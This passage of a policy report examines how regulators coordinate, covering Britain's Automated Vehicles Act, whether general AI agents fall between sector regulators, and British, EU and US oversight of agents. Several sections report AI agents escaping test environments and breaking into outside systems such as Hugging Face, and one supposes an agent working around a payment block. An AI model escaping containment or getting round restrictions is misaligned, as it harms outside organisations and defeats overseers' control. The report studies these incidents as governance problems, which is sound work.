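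Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress requires agencies to coordinate, it may become less clear who answers to the president for the result.

Freeman and Rossi support their case with examples, mostly of agencies that managed to cooperate. They do not compare similar agencies with and without each tool. Nine years later, Camacho and Glicksman found that useful evidence on the trade-offs between different structures was still lacking.

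In *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012), Freeman and Rossi put their proposals to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work. That June, the Conference recommended that agencies write policies for coordinating with one another, share good practice and publish agreements with broad effects on policy. GAO had found that seven of the nine financial regulators it reviewed had no written policy for coordinating their rules. Freeman and Rossi also suggested expiry dates for agreements, so that agencies would have to revisit them. The Conference can only advise, so its recommendation depended on the willingness of agencies that had neglected coordination before.

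### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the fullest attempt to bring a self-driving vehicle, its driving and its operator under one scheme. It has four main elements:

- Authorisation. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Draft principles, which Simmons & Simmons summarise, call for safety at least equal to that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives.
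- Operator licensing. A company needs a licence to run journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it.
- Disclosure. Companies must give the government safety information. Withholding it or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury.
- Investigation. Government inspectors can investigate incidents in order to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. The road safety body PACTS describes the investigative powers as broad.

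The Act would fill the largest gap in the American system by having a national authority assess the driving before the public relied on it. Its disclosure offences address the kind of omission Cruise made in its crash reports. The inspectors may be less independent than the American safety board, since the transport secretary both appoints them and authorises the vehicles.

Most of the scheme is not yet working. In August 2025 only the Act's general provisions were in force, according to the law firm SHMA (2025). Ministers had hoped for cars without safety drivers as early as 2026, but Auto Express reports that the government moved its target to the second half of 2027. The official *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also aims for 2027. The consultation on the safety principles closed in September 2026, and the main regulations are still to come. Limits on advertising a car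 as "self-driving" take effect on 7 January 2027.

The first major part to take effect, on 15 May 2026, created permits for automated passenger services. A permit replaces certain taxi, minicab and bus licences. For a service like a taxi, the government needs consent from every local licensing authority whose area the service would cover. An authority that does not reply in time counts as having consented.

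### The divisions that remain in Britain

Transport for London (TfL) licenses London's ordinary taxis and minicabs, but the DVSA grants permits for driverless ones. In October, the London Assembly transport committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called on the government to transfer that power to TfL. It objected that TfL has only one opportunity to influence a permit and no say over testing on London's streets. The Department for Transport (2026) had explained in July that the arrangement follows the recommendation of the Law Commissions, Britain's official law reform bodies.

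TfL can veto a service before it starts by withholding consent. After that, the London Assembly notes, the DVSA holds the power to vary, suspend or withdraw the permit. In California, evidence of the worst problems emerged only after approval. If driverless taxis began to delay London's buses, TfL would probably have the best information but would need the DVSA to act.

London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permit. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel and remain legally responsible. The driver is the public safeguard, as in Tesla's service in California. When the service launched, no operator in London had completed even the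 first stage of the permit process. According to the London Assembly, TfL had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial.

Companies could also run driverless shopping or food deliveries without TfL's approval, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. That would leave a gap in TfL's power over traffic problems those vehicles caused, although national vehicle rules would still apply. Authority also differs between England, Scotland and Wales. The law firm Burges Salmon says the DVSA administers permits for bus-like services in all three, but for taxi-like services only in England.

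### What each tool can cure

| Tool | Gap | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | Supplies information, but no new power | Little effect | Can reveal it early, but may not settle it |
| Written agreement | Can supply information, but no new power | Can decide who acts, while agencies honour it | Can align procedures, but cannot change statutes |
| Joint rules | No new power | Can replace two sets of requirements with one | Strong cure where both agencies have the power to agree |
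| Lead agency | May overcome unwillingness, if it can enforce deadlines | Can combine separate reviews | Cures it only if the leader can overrule the others |
| Shared testing | Supplies information about new systems | Can let reviews run in parallel | Can reveal it, but binds only the participants |
| Independent investigator | Supplies information and adds pressure to act, but no power | Little effect | Can expose it, but cannot settle it |
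| Preemption | Can create a gap in power | Removes it where one level of government must withdraw | Removes it, once the scope of the law is clear |
| Merger | No new power unless the legislature adds it | May leave it in place inside the new body | Provides a common superior who can settle it |

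## Do general AI agents fall between sector regulators?

Joint rules, lead agencies and the other tools for coordinating regulators help only if some regulator already has power over the system in question. Whether that is true of general AI agents is in dispute. The argument that they fall between sector regulators has four premises:

1. One general agent acts in many sectors.
2. A sector regulator's power depends on a firm it licenses or on a product's intended use.
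3. Some harms arise from a combination of steps in different sectors, or from the underlying model.
4. No sector regulator can inspect or correct the source of those harms.

If all four are true, sector regulators leave some hazards unaddressed. There may still be no gap, because a horizontal regulator might deal with them.

### One agent in many sectors

A general agent combines a language model with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. A user who connects a bank account brings the agent into finance without anyone building a new product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that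 the agent chooses how to achieve the goal the user sets. Even the provider may not know in advance which sectors a task will involve.

Activities have long crossed regulatory boundaries, and most cause no trouble. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared international framework. Agents have no equivalent of a flight plan, and a pharmacy that receives an order may not know that it is dealing with an agent.

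Firms can also make their agents less general. Conventional risk assessment starts with a full list of what a system will do, which nobody can write for a general agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage for this reason, and that companies usually respond by restricting an agent's actions until an assessor can list them. A health regulator could assess an agent that can only dispute hospital bills as a specialised product. The argument therefore applies only to agents that remain general after their providers and deployers have restricted them.

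### Licensed firms and intended uses

A pharmacy board can discipline a pharmacy, and the FDA can regulate software intended to diagnose patients, but a general agent is usually neither a licensed firm nor a product with a declared medical purpose. It can also fall outside the authority of a regulator whose powers cover only one kind of service. According to Reed and colleagues, the British communications regulator Ofcom could examine how the social network X dealt with illegal AI-generated images on its platform, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

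The EU's AI Act covers every sector, but its strictest duties also depend on intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses under the Act's risk categories. The Act was still a draft then, but some of the difficulty remains. An agent that analyses leases is probably outside the high-risk category until someone uses it in a lawsuit, where its work may be close to weighing evidence for a court. *Mind The Gap* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the Act's reliance on a fixed purpose, since an agent finds new ways to reach its goal while running. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would reduce the problem by treating general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

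The best objection to the idea that general AI agents fall between sector regulators is that the law binds the deployer whatever tool it uses. A bank that hands a task to an agent still answers to its regulator, which does not need a separate power over the software. Authorities have already rejected the excuse that a machine made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

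This objection holds for most businesses but is weaker for households, where a private person deploys the agent. No sector regulator licenses people to manage their own affairs, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

Even a business may be responsible for an agent that it cannot correct. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, an update to a base model can introduce errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing about the update or being able to reverse it. Firms along the chain may also add system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that if the model shows bias, a deployer often cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, one that another firm added earlier, or both together.

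A regulator can still protect a bank's customers by fining the bank until it stops using a faulty agent. But the fault stays in the model, which other firms may go on using. Penalties can also discourage firms from looking for faults. Reed and colleagues note that a firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance.

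### Harms from combinations and from the model

A set of agents can fail even if each one passes its own tests. Reid and colleagues explain that such failures emerge from the agents' interactions and often take time to spread and grow, so testers have to run the whole system over many rounds. That is hard when the parts belong to different firms. One workflow may combine a model, retrieval software, third-party tools and sub-agents from several contributors, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026).

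Agents can also cause harm together without communicating. If many firms use agents built on similar models, the agents may respond to the same news in the same way, which Reed and colleagues warn could move financial markets faster than human herding does. A financial regulator could at least watch for this, because all the effects fall in one sector.

Some harms from AI models fall outside any regulator's sector. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found 35 documents about the incident in its collection of public sources. The incident involved no patient, borrower or passenger for a sector regulator to protect. Computer crime law still applied, but it works after the event and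 is mostly written for human offenders.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make the best case for leaving most regulation to sector law. They argue that a general model's risks depend on its use. Writing children's stories raises questions about suitable content, drafting legal documents raises questions about confidentiality, and each use already has its own law and experts. A rule for the model itself has to ignore those details and rely on technical features such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. They expect such rules to apply broadly but have little substance.

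This argument is persuasive for harms that belong to one use, but less so when the same fault appears in several. Suppose an update makes an agent misread day-first dates. Some users pay bills late, some miss appointments and others order medicine in the wrong week. Five regulators might each receive four complaints and treat them as isolated mistakes, although one regulator that received all twenty would probably investigate. None of the five has the information to recognise the common cause, even though each can act in its own sector.

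### Horizontal regulators

A data protection authority can follow personal information from a hospital to a bank to a taxi company. A consumer protection agency can pursue a provider that makes false claims, whichever sector its agent works in. The most serious objection to the claim that agents escape oversight is that these bodies do not need to know in advance what an agent is for.

A data protection authority can ask whether an agent was entitled to read a prescription, but it has little power to act if the agent had permission and ordered the medicine too late. Consumer protection agencies can address more kinds of harm, but they mostly act after the harm has happened.

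The AI Act comes closest to covering both the model and its uses, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the firms that make an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts between these firms and the makers of high-risk systems. It requires providers to report serious incidents only once they can establish a causal link to the AI. That is difficult if the model, a tool and the deployer's settings all contributed and a different firm holds the records for each.

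Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the main problem is "regulatory fit" rather than scope, because existing law applies to agents in principle but works poorly in practice. That seems right for Europe, and it weakens the simplest form of the gap argument. Horizontal regulators already have power over many of the hazards that sector regulators miss, but they usually lack timely information about what agents do.

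### Can deployers press their suppliers?

Liability could fill some of the gaps between sector regulators without a new regulator. A hospital that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to demand evidence of safety from the agent's provider, which then has reason to press the model's developer for it. The hospital can apply this pressure without understanding the model, as long as it can refuse to buy the agent.

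British financial regulation provides some evidence that this works. When a financial firm outsources important functions, it must make sure the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that technology suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. But a regulator had written the demands, and the buyers were valuable customers. The researchers expect providers to resist such terms for agents, because an agent's mistakes are hard to predict.

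A small deployer has much less influence. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 5,000 clinics $2,000 a year, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The flaw costs the clinics $10 million a year in total, so the repair is worthwhile. But no clinic would pay more than $2,000 a year to be rid of it, and the developer would lose little if one clinic cancelled its subscription. To get the flaw fixed, the clinics would have to act together, or a court would have to make the developer pay for the harm.

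The market for models gives deployers some choice. Cen and colleagues used news articles, press releases and company blogs to map relationships between AI organisations. The most connected tenth of companies with ties involving models held about 85 per cent of those ties. By another measure, the ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies had equal shares of them, which is far from a monopoly. Both figures are based on publicly reported relationships rather than sales, and the researchers began their search with 36 large model developers, so the figures are only a rough guide to bargaining power. The researchers think a measure based on revenue would probably show more concentration.

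Courts also have difficulty with shared responsibility. American product liability law can hold every firm in the chain of sale liable and leave them to settle who pays. But Wang and colleagues explain that a component's supplier is generally liable only if the component was itself defective, integrating it made it defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. To apply this test, a court must be able to tell the component from the finished product, which may be impossible once a deployer has retrained a model for its own purpose. Liability also usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a developer can say that it never foresaw a particular use.

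Europe's revised Product Liability Directive has made such claims easier. It extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective software and components, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But a claimant still has to show a defect, and there may be no defective part if every firm made a reasonable choice and the harm came from how those choices interacted. The 2025 study of AI supply chains calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

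### A household agent and a hospital bill

An invented case shows how these arguments apply. A woman in San Francisco who takes a blood thinner every day has just had a short hospital stay. She asks a general agent to sort out the bill and refill her prescription. The agent reads her medical records, finds a charge for a scan she never had and disputes it. It also pays what she owes, orders the medicine and books a robotaxi to take her to the pharmacy.

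The table simplifies American law and lists the main bodies for each step.

| Step | Who has power | Over which firm | Who would learn of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute the bill | State and federal health agencies | The hospital | The hospital's billing office |
| Read medical records | The federal health department; the Federal Trade Commission | The hospital; the agent's provider, once it holds the records | Possibly nobody, if the agent misreads the right file |
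| Move money | Federal and state financial regulators | The bank | The user, from her bank statement |
| Order medicine | The state pharmacy board | The pharmacy | The pharmacist, if the order does not match the prescription |
| Book a robotaxi | The DMV and the CPUC | The robotaxi company | The user, if the car arrives at the wrong time or place |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) similarly links the actions of nine categories of agent to the European laws they trigger. In the American example, the agent's provider appears in only one row. Federal medical privacy law binds the hospital, but it generally stops protecting records once a patient sends them to an app she has chosen. The Federal Trade Commission can then act if the provider misuses the records.

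Existing safeguards would still catch many mistakes. If the agent orders the wrong drug, the pharmacist should notice that it does not match the prescription. If the agent disputes a correct charge, the hospital can refuse to remove it. Payments are less secure. The law protects bank customers against unauthorised transfers, but the bank could argue that she authorised this one by giving the agent access to her account.

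### The same steps in a harmful order

Suppose the woman has $700 in her account and will be paid in a week. The corrected bill is $800, due in 30 days. The medicine and the ride cost $90 together, and she has two days of tablets left. The agent orders the medicine and the ride straight away and pays the bill after payday, without any problems.

In a variation of this case, the only change is that the hospital offers the woman a 20 per cent discount if she pays today. The agent has instructions to save money and avoid an overdraft, so it pays $640, which leaves $60. It puts off the medicine and the ride until payday. The woman saves $160 but goes five days without her blood thinner, which raises her risk of a stroke.

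Every firm acted lawfully. The hospital was allowed to offer a discount, and the bank made a payment its customer had authorized. The pharmacy filled the order on the day it arrived, and the robotaxi drove safely. Each regulator in the table could inspect the firm it oversees and find nothing wrong. The pharmacist might notice that the refill was late, but would not know that a hospital discount was why.

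Permission to read the medical records does not settle the matter either. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish an agent's access to data from its rights to draw inferences, use tools and take actions. The woman was happy for the agent to know about her prescription, but she was harmed by how the agent weighed it against a discount.

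The agent's provider may hold a log of the whole sequence, but none of the regulators in the table routinely receives it. The records would be more scattered if the agent had delegated the payment to another firm's agent. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs stay within that organisation unless the organisations have built a way to combine them.

The Federal Trade Commission could act against the provider under its power over unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid. California's attorney general could enforce state consumer law, and the woman could sue. But she may never connect the stroke with the discount, and if she doesn't complain, neither public body is likely to hear of it. After the harm, the problem is mainly this lack of information. There is also a lack of power to act earlier, since none of the regulators in the table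 could have required the provider to test how its agent ranks medicine against savings.

A careless nephew could have made the same mistake, and relatives don't need a regulator, but the agent serves far more people. If a million people use it and it makes this kind of error for one in 10,000 of them each year, a single fault that the provider could correct puts 100 people at risk.

### Agents compared with cars, drones and medical devices

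Regulators of physical systems have usually had something definite to approve. General agents provide much less of it:

| | Driverless car | Delivery drone | Medical device | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | A design domain of roads and conditions | An authorised area and height | Specified patients and conditions | Whatever tools and accounts the user connects |
| Purpose | Driving | Carrying parcels | Diagnosing or treating a stated condition | Any task the user sets |
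| Updates | Frequent, and one change can affect a whole fleet | May need fresh approval | Significant changes may need fresh review | Frequent, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge |
| Place | Public roads | National airspace | Usually a clinic or a home | Online services, often in several countries |

The lack of a defined operating domain matters most, because no regulator could test everything a general agent might do. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million five-step sequences (20⁵), even before counting what it writes or buys at each step. Good results in one setting also may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After early losses, an improved version did much better in the company's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the headquarters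 of the *Wall Street Journal*.

A stated purpose makes a test possible. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can test a single-task system against a clear target, over a known range of inputs, and reproduce the result. Utah could count how often doctors agreed with an AI's prescription renewals because the AI did nothing else. For a general agent, evaluators have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may predict little about how well the agent would handle a hospital bill.

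Car makers and AI developers both change their software often. The company that changes a robotaxi's software also runs the service and answers to the regulator, but a firm that deploys an AI agent may be two or three contracts away from whoever changed the model.

Of these lessons, concurrent approval transfers worst to general agents. Two approvals are manageable for a robotaxi, but a general agent might need approval from every regulator whose sector it could enter. If ten regulators each wrongly refused 10 per cent of safe agents, and their mistakes were independent, all ten would approve only about 35 per cent of safe agents (0.9¹⁰). Each regulator would also judge only the step in its own sector, so all ten could approve the agent that delayed the blood thinner.

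Independent evidence is also valuable for regulating general AI agents. Austin's school district had its own footage of Waymo's cars, and banks, pharmacies and hospitals similarly have their own records of what agents do. Each institution's records show only part of what happened, so someone would have to combine them.

Comparison with a competent human also partly works for general agents. Britain plans to judge self-driving cars against careful and competent drivers, and Reed and colleagues suggest a similar standard for agents, judged by people who do the same work. An experienced billing clerk could say whether the agent disputed the scan properly. Finding someone to judge the whole sequence is harder, since no profession covers a household's medicine, money and transport together.

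California's freeway order against Waymo is another precedent, because it left the rest of the service running. An authority with power over an agent's provider could similarly order the provider to switch off payments but let the agent keep booking appointments. The provider could probably do this for every user within hours. But while a car barred from freeways has to use other roads, where the DMV has already approved it, an agent barred from making payments might email the bank or ask another agent to pay. The authority would therefore have to check that the provider had blocked those workarounds too.

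## Who oversees AI agents now

The European Union has a regulator with direct power over the companies that develop general AI models. Britain relies on regulators whose main powers predate AI agents. In the United States, federal agencies and the states share responsibility with the companies, which have made voluntary commitments.

### Britain: existing regulators and existing law

Britain has no general AI law. A government white paper in 2023 left AI to the existing regulators, each applying shared principles in its own field. Four of them coordinate their work on digital services through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF):

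- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.
- Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety.

The four regulators set out their joint thinking in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March. They meant it to prompt debate, and it does not state any member's policy. It sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy:

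| Level | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out a single request, such as summarising a document |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and suggests what to do next, but leaves the user to act |
| Operator | Completes a limited task once authorised, such as submitting an expense claim |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates longer work, but needs approval for high-impact decisions |
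| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help |

In March the regulators placed most practical uses at the assistant and operator levels and considered the top two levels mostly theoretical. That assessment soon looked dated, because in July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two AI developers described agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

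The levels have no legal force. A firm's duties depend on what its agent does and whom it affects, so even a fairly simple agent can come under several regulators.

### One shop assistant, four regulators

The forum illustrates this with a large retailer's customer assistant. The assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and refunds, and applies personal discounts. It could fall within the remits of all four regulators:

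| Regulator | What could bring the assistant within its remit | What the law may require |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Using personal data, or deciding by itself whether to offer credit | Clear information for customers, and meaningful human involvement in significant decisions |
| FCA | Recommending store credit or insurance | Authorisation, and good outcomes for customers |
| Ofcom | Searching more than one website or database | Steps to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content |
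| CMA | Handling refunds, steering customers away from rivals' offers, or colluding on prices | Fair treatment of customers, and independent pricing |

A small design choice can bring an AI agent under another regulator. An assistant that searches only a retailer's own catalogue is unlikely to count as a search engine. If it also checks prices on competitors' websites, Ofcom might treat it as one under the Online Safety Act.

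The four regulators' powers overlap, with little concurrent approval. The retailer might need the FCA's permission before offering financial services, but the other three would mostly act after the assistant was in use.

All four regulators agree that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". A company that hands a task to an agent is still responsible for obeying the law. This is a reasonable reading of British law, but it doesn't mean the law covers every hazard. Their forum considered only risks within its members' remits, which exclude areas such as medical devices and vehicles. A product can also fall under one regime but not another. Ofcom, for example, could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service.

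The CMA probably has the broadest power over companies that sell agents to the public. It can decide for itself whether a firm has broken consumer law, then fine it or order it to compensate customers. The law applies to a firm's decisions whether a person or an AI made them. The CMA can also designate a technology company with entrenched market power and impose rules on its conduct, but this power covers competition and consumer choice, not safety in general.

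### What firms told the British regulators

The forum asked for views in autumn 2025 and held roundtables in London and Edinburgh. In a summary published on 10 April, DRCF (2026) lists the main points that firms raised:

- **Speed.** Agents act much faster than people can check them. One answer is to release new abilities in stages and monitor them in real time.
- **Consent.** An agent may keep working long after the user's first instruction. Firms suggested that its authority should expire when the task ends, for instance once it has secured a mortgage.
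- **Responsibility.** It can be hard to tell who is answerable when one company's agent works inside another company's systems. Firms proposed tiers of liability and "Know Your Agent" checks, which would verify an agent's identity and permissions.
- **Consistency.** Firms wanted common standards for everything a user does through an agent, so that they would not have to reconcile several regulators' demands.

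They also opposed a simple legal division between "agentic" and other AI, preferring duties that increase with an agent's autonomy and the risks of its task.

The March paper identifies two more problems for the public. If several agents combine personal data, it may be unclear which company controls the data and must comply with data protection law. Customers may also not know which company to complain to. These are mainly gaps in information, because a regulator may have power over every company involved and still not know which one caused the harm. Respondents also asked the regulators to consider the duties of model developers, including for fraud. Doing so could expose a gap in the regulators' powers if the law covers only the firm using the model.

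Some industry respondents said it was impractical to monitor every step when several agents make a decision together, and wanted regulators to focus on outputs and outcomes. This would be cheaper, but it could miss harm caused by the sequence of steps. For example, the agent that paid a hospital bill and delayed a woman's blood thinner made a valid payment and later placed a valid order for the drug, so neither output would have looked wrong on its own.

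The April summary reflects the concerns of firms that build or use agents, so it is better evidence of compliance problems than of harm to consumers. The regulators are also gathering their own evidence. The CMA has built agents that go through online purchases to detect drip pricing, where a seller reveals compulsory charges late in the purchase. The FCA is testing AI with firms as they deploy it and plans to publish an evaluation by the end of March 2027. The ICO will write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

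### The European Union: separate supervisors for models and systems

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities, which already check product safety, generally enforce the rules for high-risk AI systems.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU added an exception in 2026 under which the AI Office supervises both a model and the system built on it if the same company develops both. If a company builds an agent on another firm's model, a national authority still supervises the agent, while the AI Office supervises the model.

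Suppose a model developer sells schools an agent that marks exams, and a Dutch company sells a competing agent built on the same model. Both agents would probably be high-risk, although the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. If both mark unfairly, the AI Office can investigate the whole of the developer's agent, including the model. It can also investigate the model behind the Dutch agent, but a Dutch authority is responsible for the instructions, tools and settings that the Dutch company added. Neither regulator can be sure why the Dutch agent marks unfairly without the other's evidence.

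The companies have a similar problem. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor it, interpret its output and stop it safely. Doing this well requires detailed knowledge of the underlying model, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough. The developer also cannot foresee every risk that arises when another company connects the model to its own tools.

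The 2026 amendments partly address this. A company that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its legal provider. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

### What the European authorities can learn and do

A developer must notify the AI Office when a model in training is expected to reach the threshold for "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that build on a model can complain to the office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office alerts. Members of the public can complain to national authorities, but the Act gives them no right to sue.

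The national authorities can demand documents and data, enter business premises without notice and, under certain conditions, inspect source code. The AI Office has similar powers to investigate models, but it needs a member state's help to use coercion there. Both the national authorities and the AI Office can impose fines and require a company to correct a fault, or to restrict or withdraw its product.

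The law requires the responsible authority to take suitable measures after a serious incident with a high-risk system, but lets the Commission choose whether to intervene after a serious incident with a model.

A voluntary code of practice explains how model developers can meet their duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Developers that follow the code must assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The code is vague about how to control an agent and does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

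### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. It first used the powers to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

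Two incidents that summer had given the demands some urgency. During tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

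Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers test models in environments the models cannot leave. Virkkunen also said the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

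The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations.

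### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the main legal question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Lawyers Constantin cites say the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests.

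The wording of the exemption helps the companies because it explicitly covers testing. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act defines these as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally gets out of a closed environment does not obviously fit that definition, even though it affects real organisations.

The Commission could reply that the companies failed in their duty to assess and reduce risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Other parts of the Act give this argument some support because they already cover some activity before release, requiring developers to notify the AI Office about certain models while they are still in training.

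The exemption is also easier to invoke because the OpenAI models were unreleased. A company would have a harder time relying on it after testing a model that customers were already using.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could demand safeguards only after a developer released a model, not while the developer was still testing what the model could do.

### The United States: agencies for banks, consumers and patients

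No single federal agency has general authority over AI agents. Each agency begins with the companies or products it already regulates:

| Field | Main bodies | What they can do about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Examine how banks use agents and require them to control the risks |
| Investment | Securities and Exchange Commission; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Enforce rules on advice, supervision and records at investment firms |
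| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Act against unfair or deceptive practices, usually after harm |
| Health | Food and Drug Administration; Department of Health and Human Services | Review medical devices and enforce privacy rules for hospitals and insurers |
| Standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Publish voluntary standards and test methods |

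Financial regulators have taken different approaches to agents. FINRA is a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their many steps can be hard to audit. It suggests that firms limit what agents can do, record their actions and decide where a person must be involved. FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

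The federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The guidance describes how banks should test and monitor the models they use in decisions such as lending. The new version appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. Banks would still have a general duty to operate safely, and examiners could still question their use of agents. But banks would have less idea what evidence examiners expected when deciding what to let an agent do.

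NIST has done the most work on agents as a technology in their own right. In early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on how to secure agents, then began an initiative on agent standards. The work could help a bank and a hospital check an agent's identity in the same way. But NIST cannot require either one to do so, and it cannot penalise a provider whose agent fails.

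A company that sells a general agent directly to households deals mainly with the Federal Trade Commission and the states, unless it intends the agent for a regulated use such as medical diagnosis.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord also covers existing systems.

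The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Auditors could give the government information it now lacks if they see the right records and the companies share the findings. But the companies choose and presumably pay the auditors. They must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start work without knowing what they will be checking against.

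The accord gives no regulator new power to stop an unsafe AI agent. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that publicly promised an audit and did not carry it out. If the company openly withdrew from the accord, the Commission would have no broken promise to punish. The accord covers only six large companies, and many agents come from smaller firms that build on those companies' models.

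### State laws and federal preemption

Some states have written binding rules where Congress has not. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes duties on these developers concerning catastrophic risks and "critical safety incidents".

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of this law with the EU's incident-reporting rules, which found several weaknesses. Companies don't have to report near misses, and there is no way to combine related incidents that are each too minor to report. A fault that made an agent confuse dates for thousands of people could cause a great deal of harm without any one case reaching the reporting threshold.

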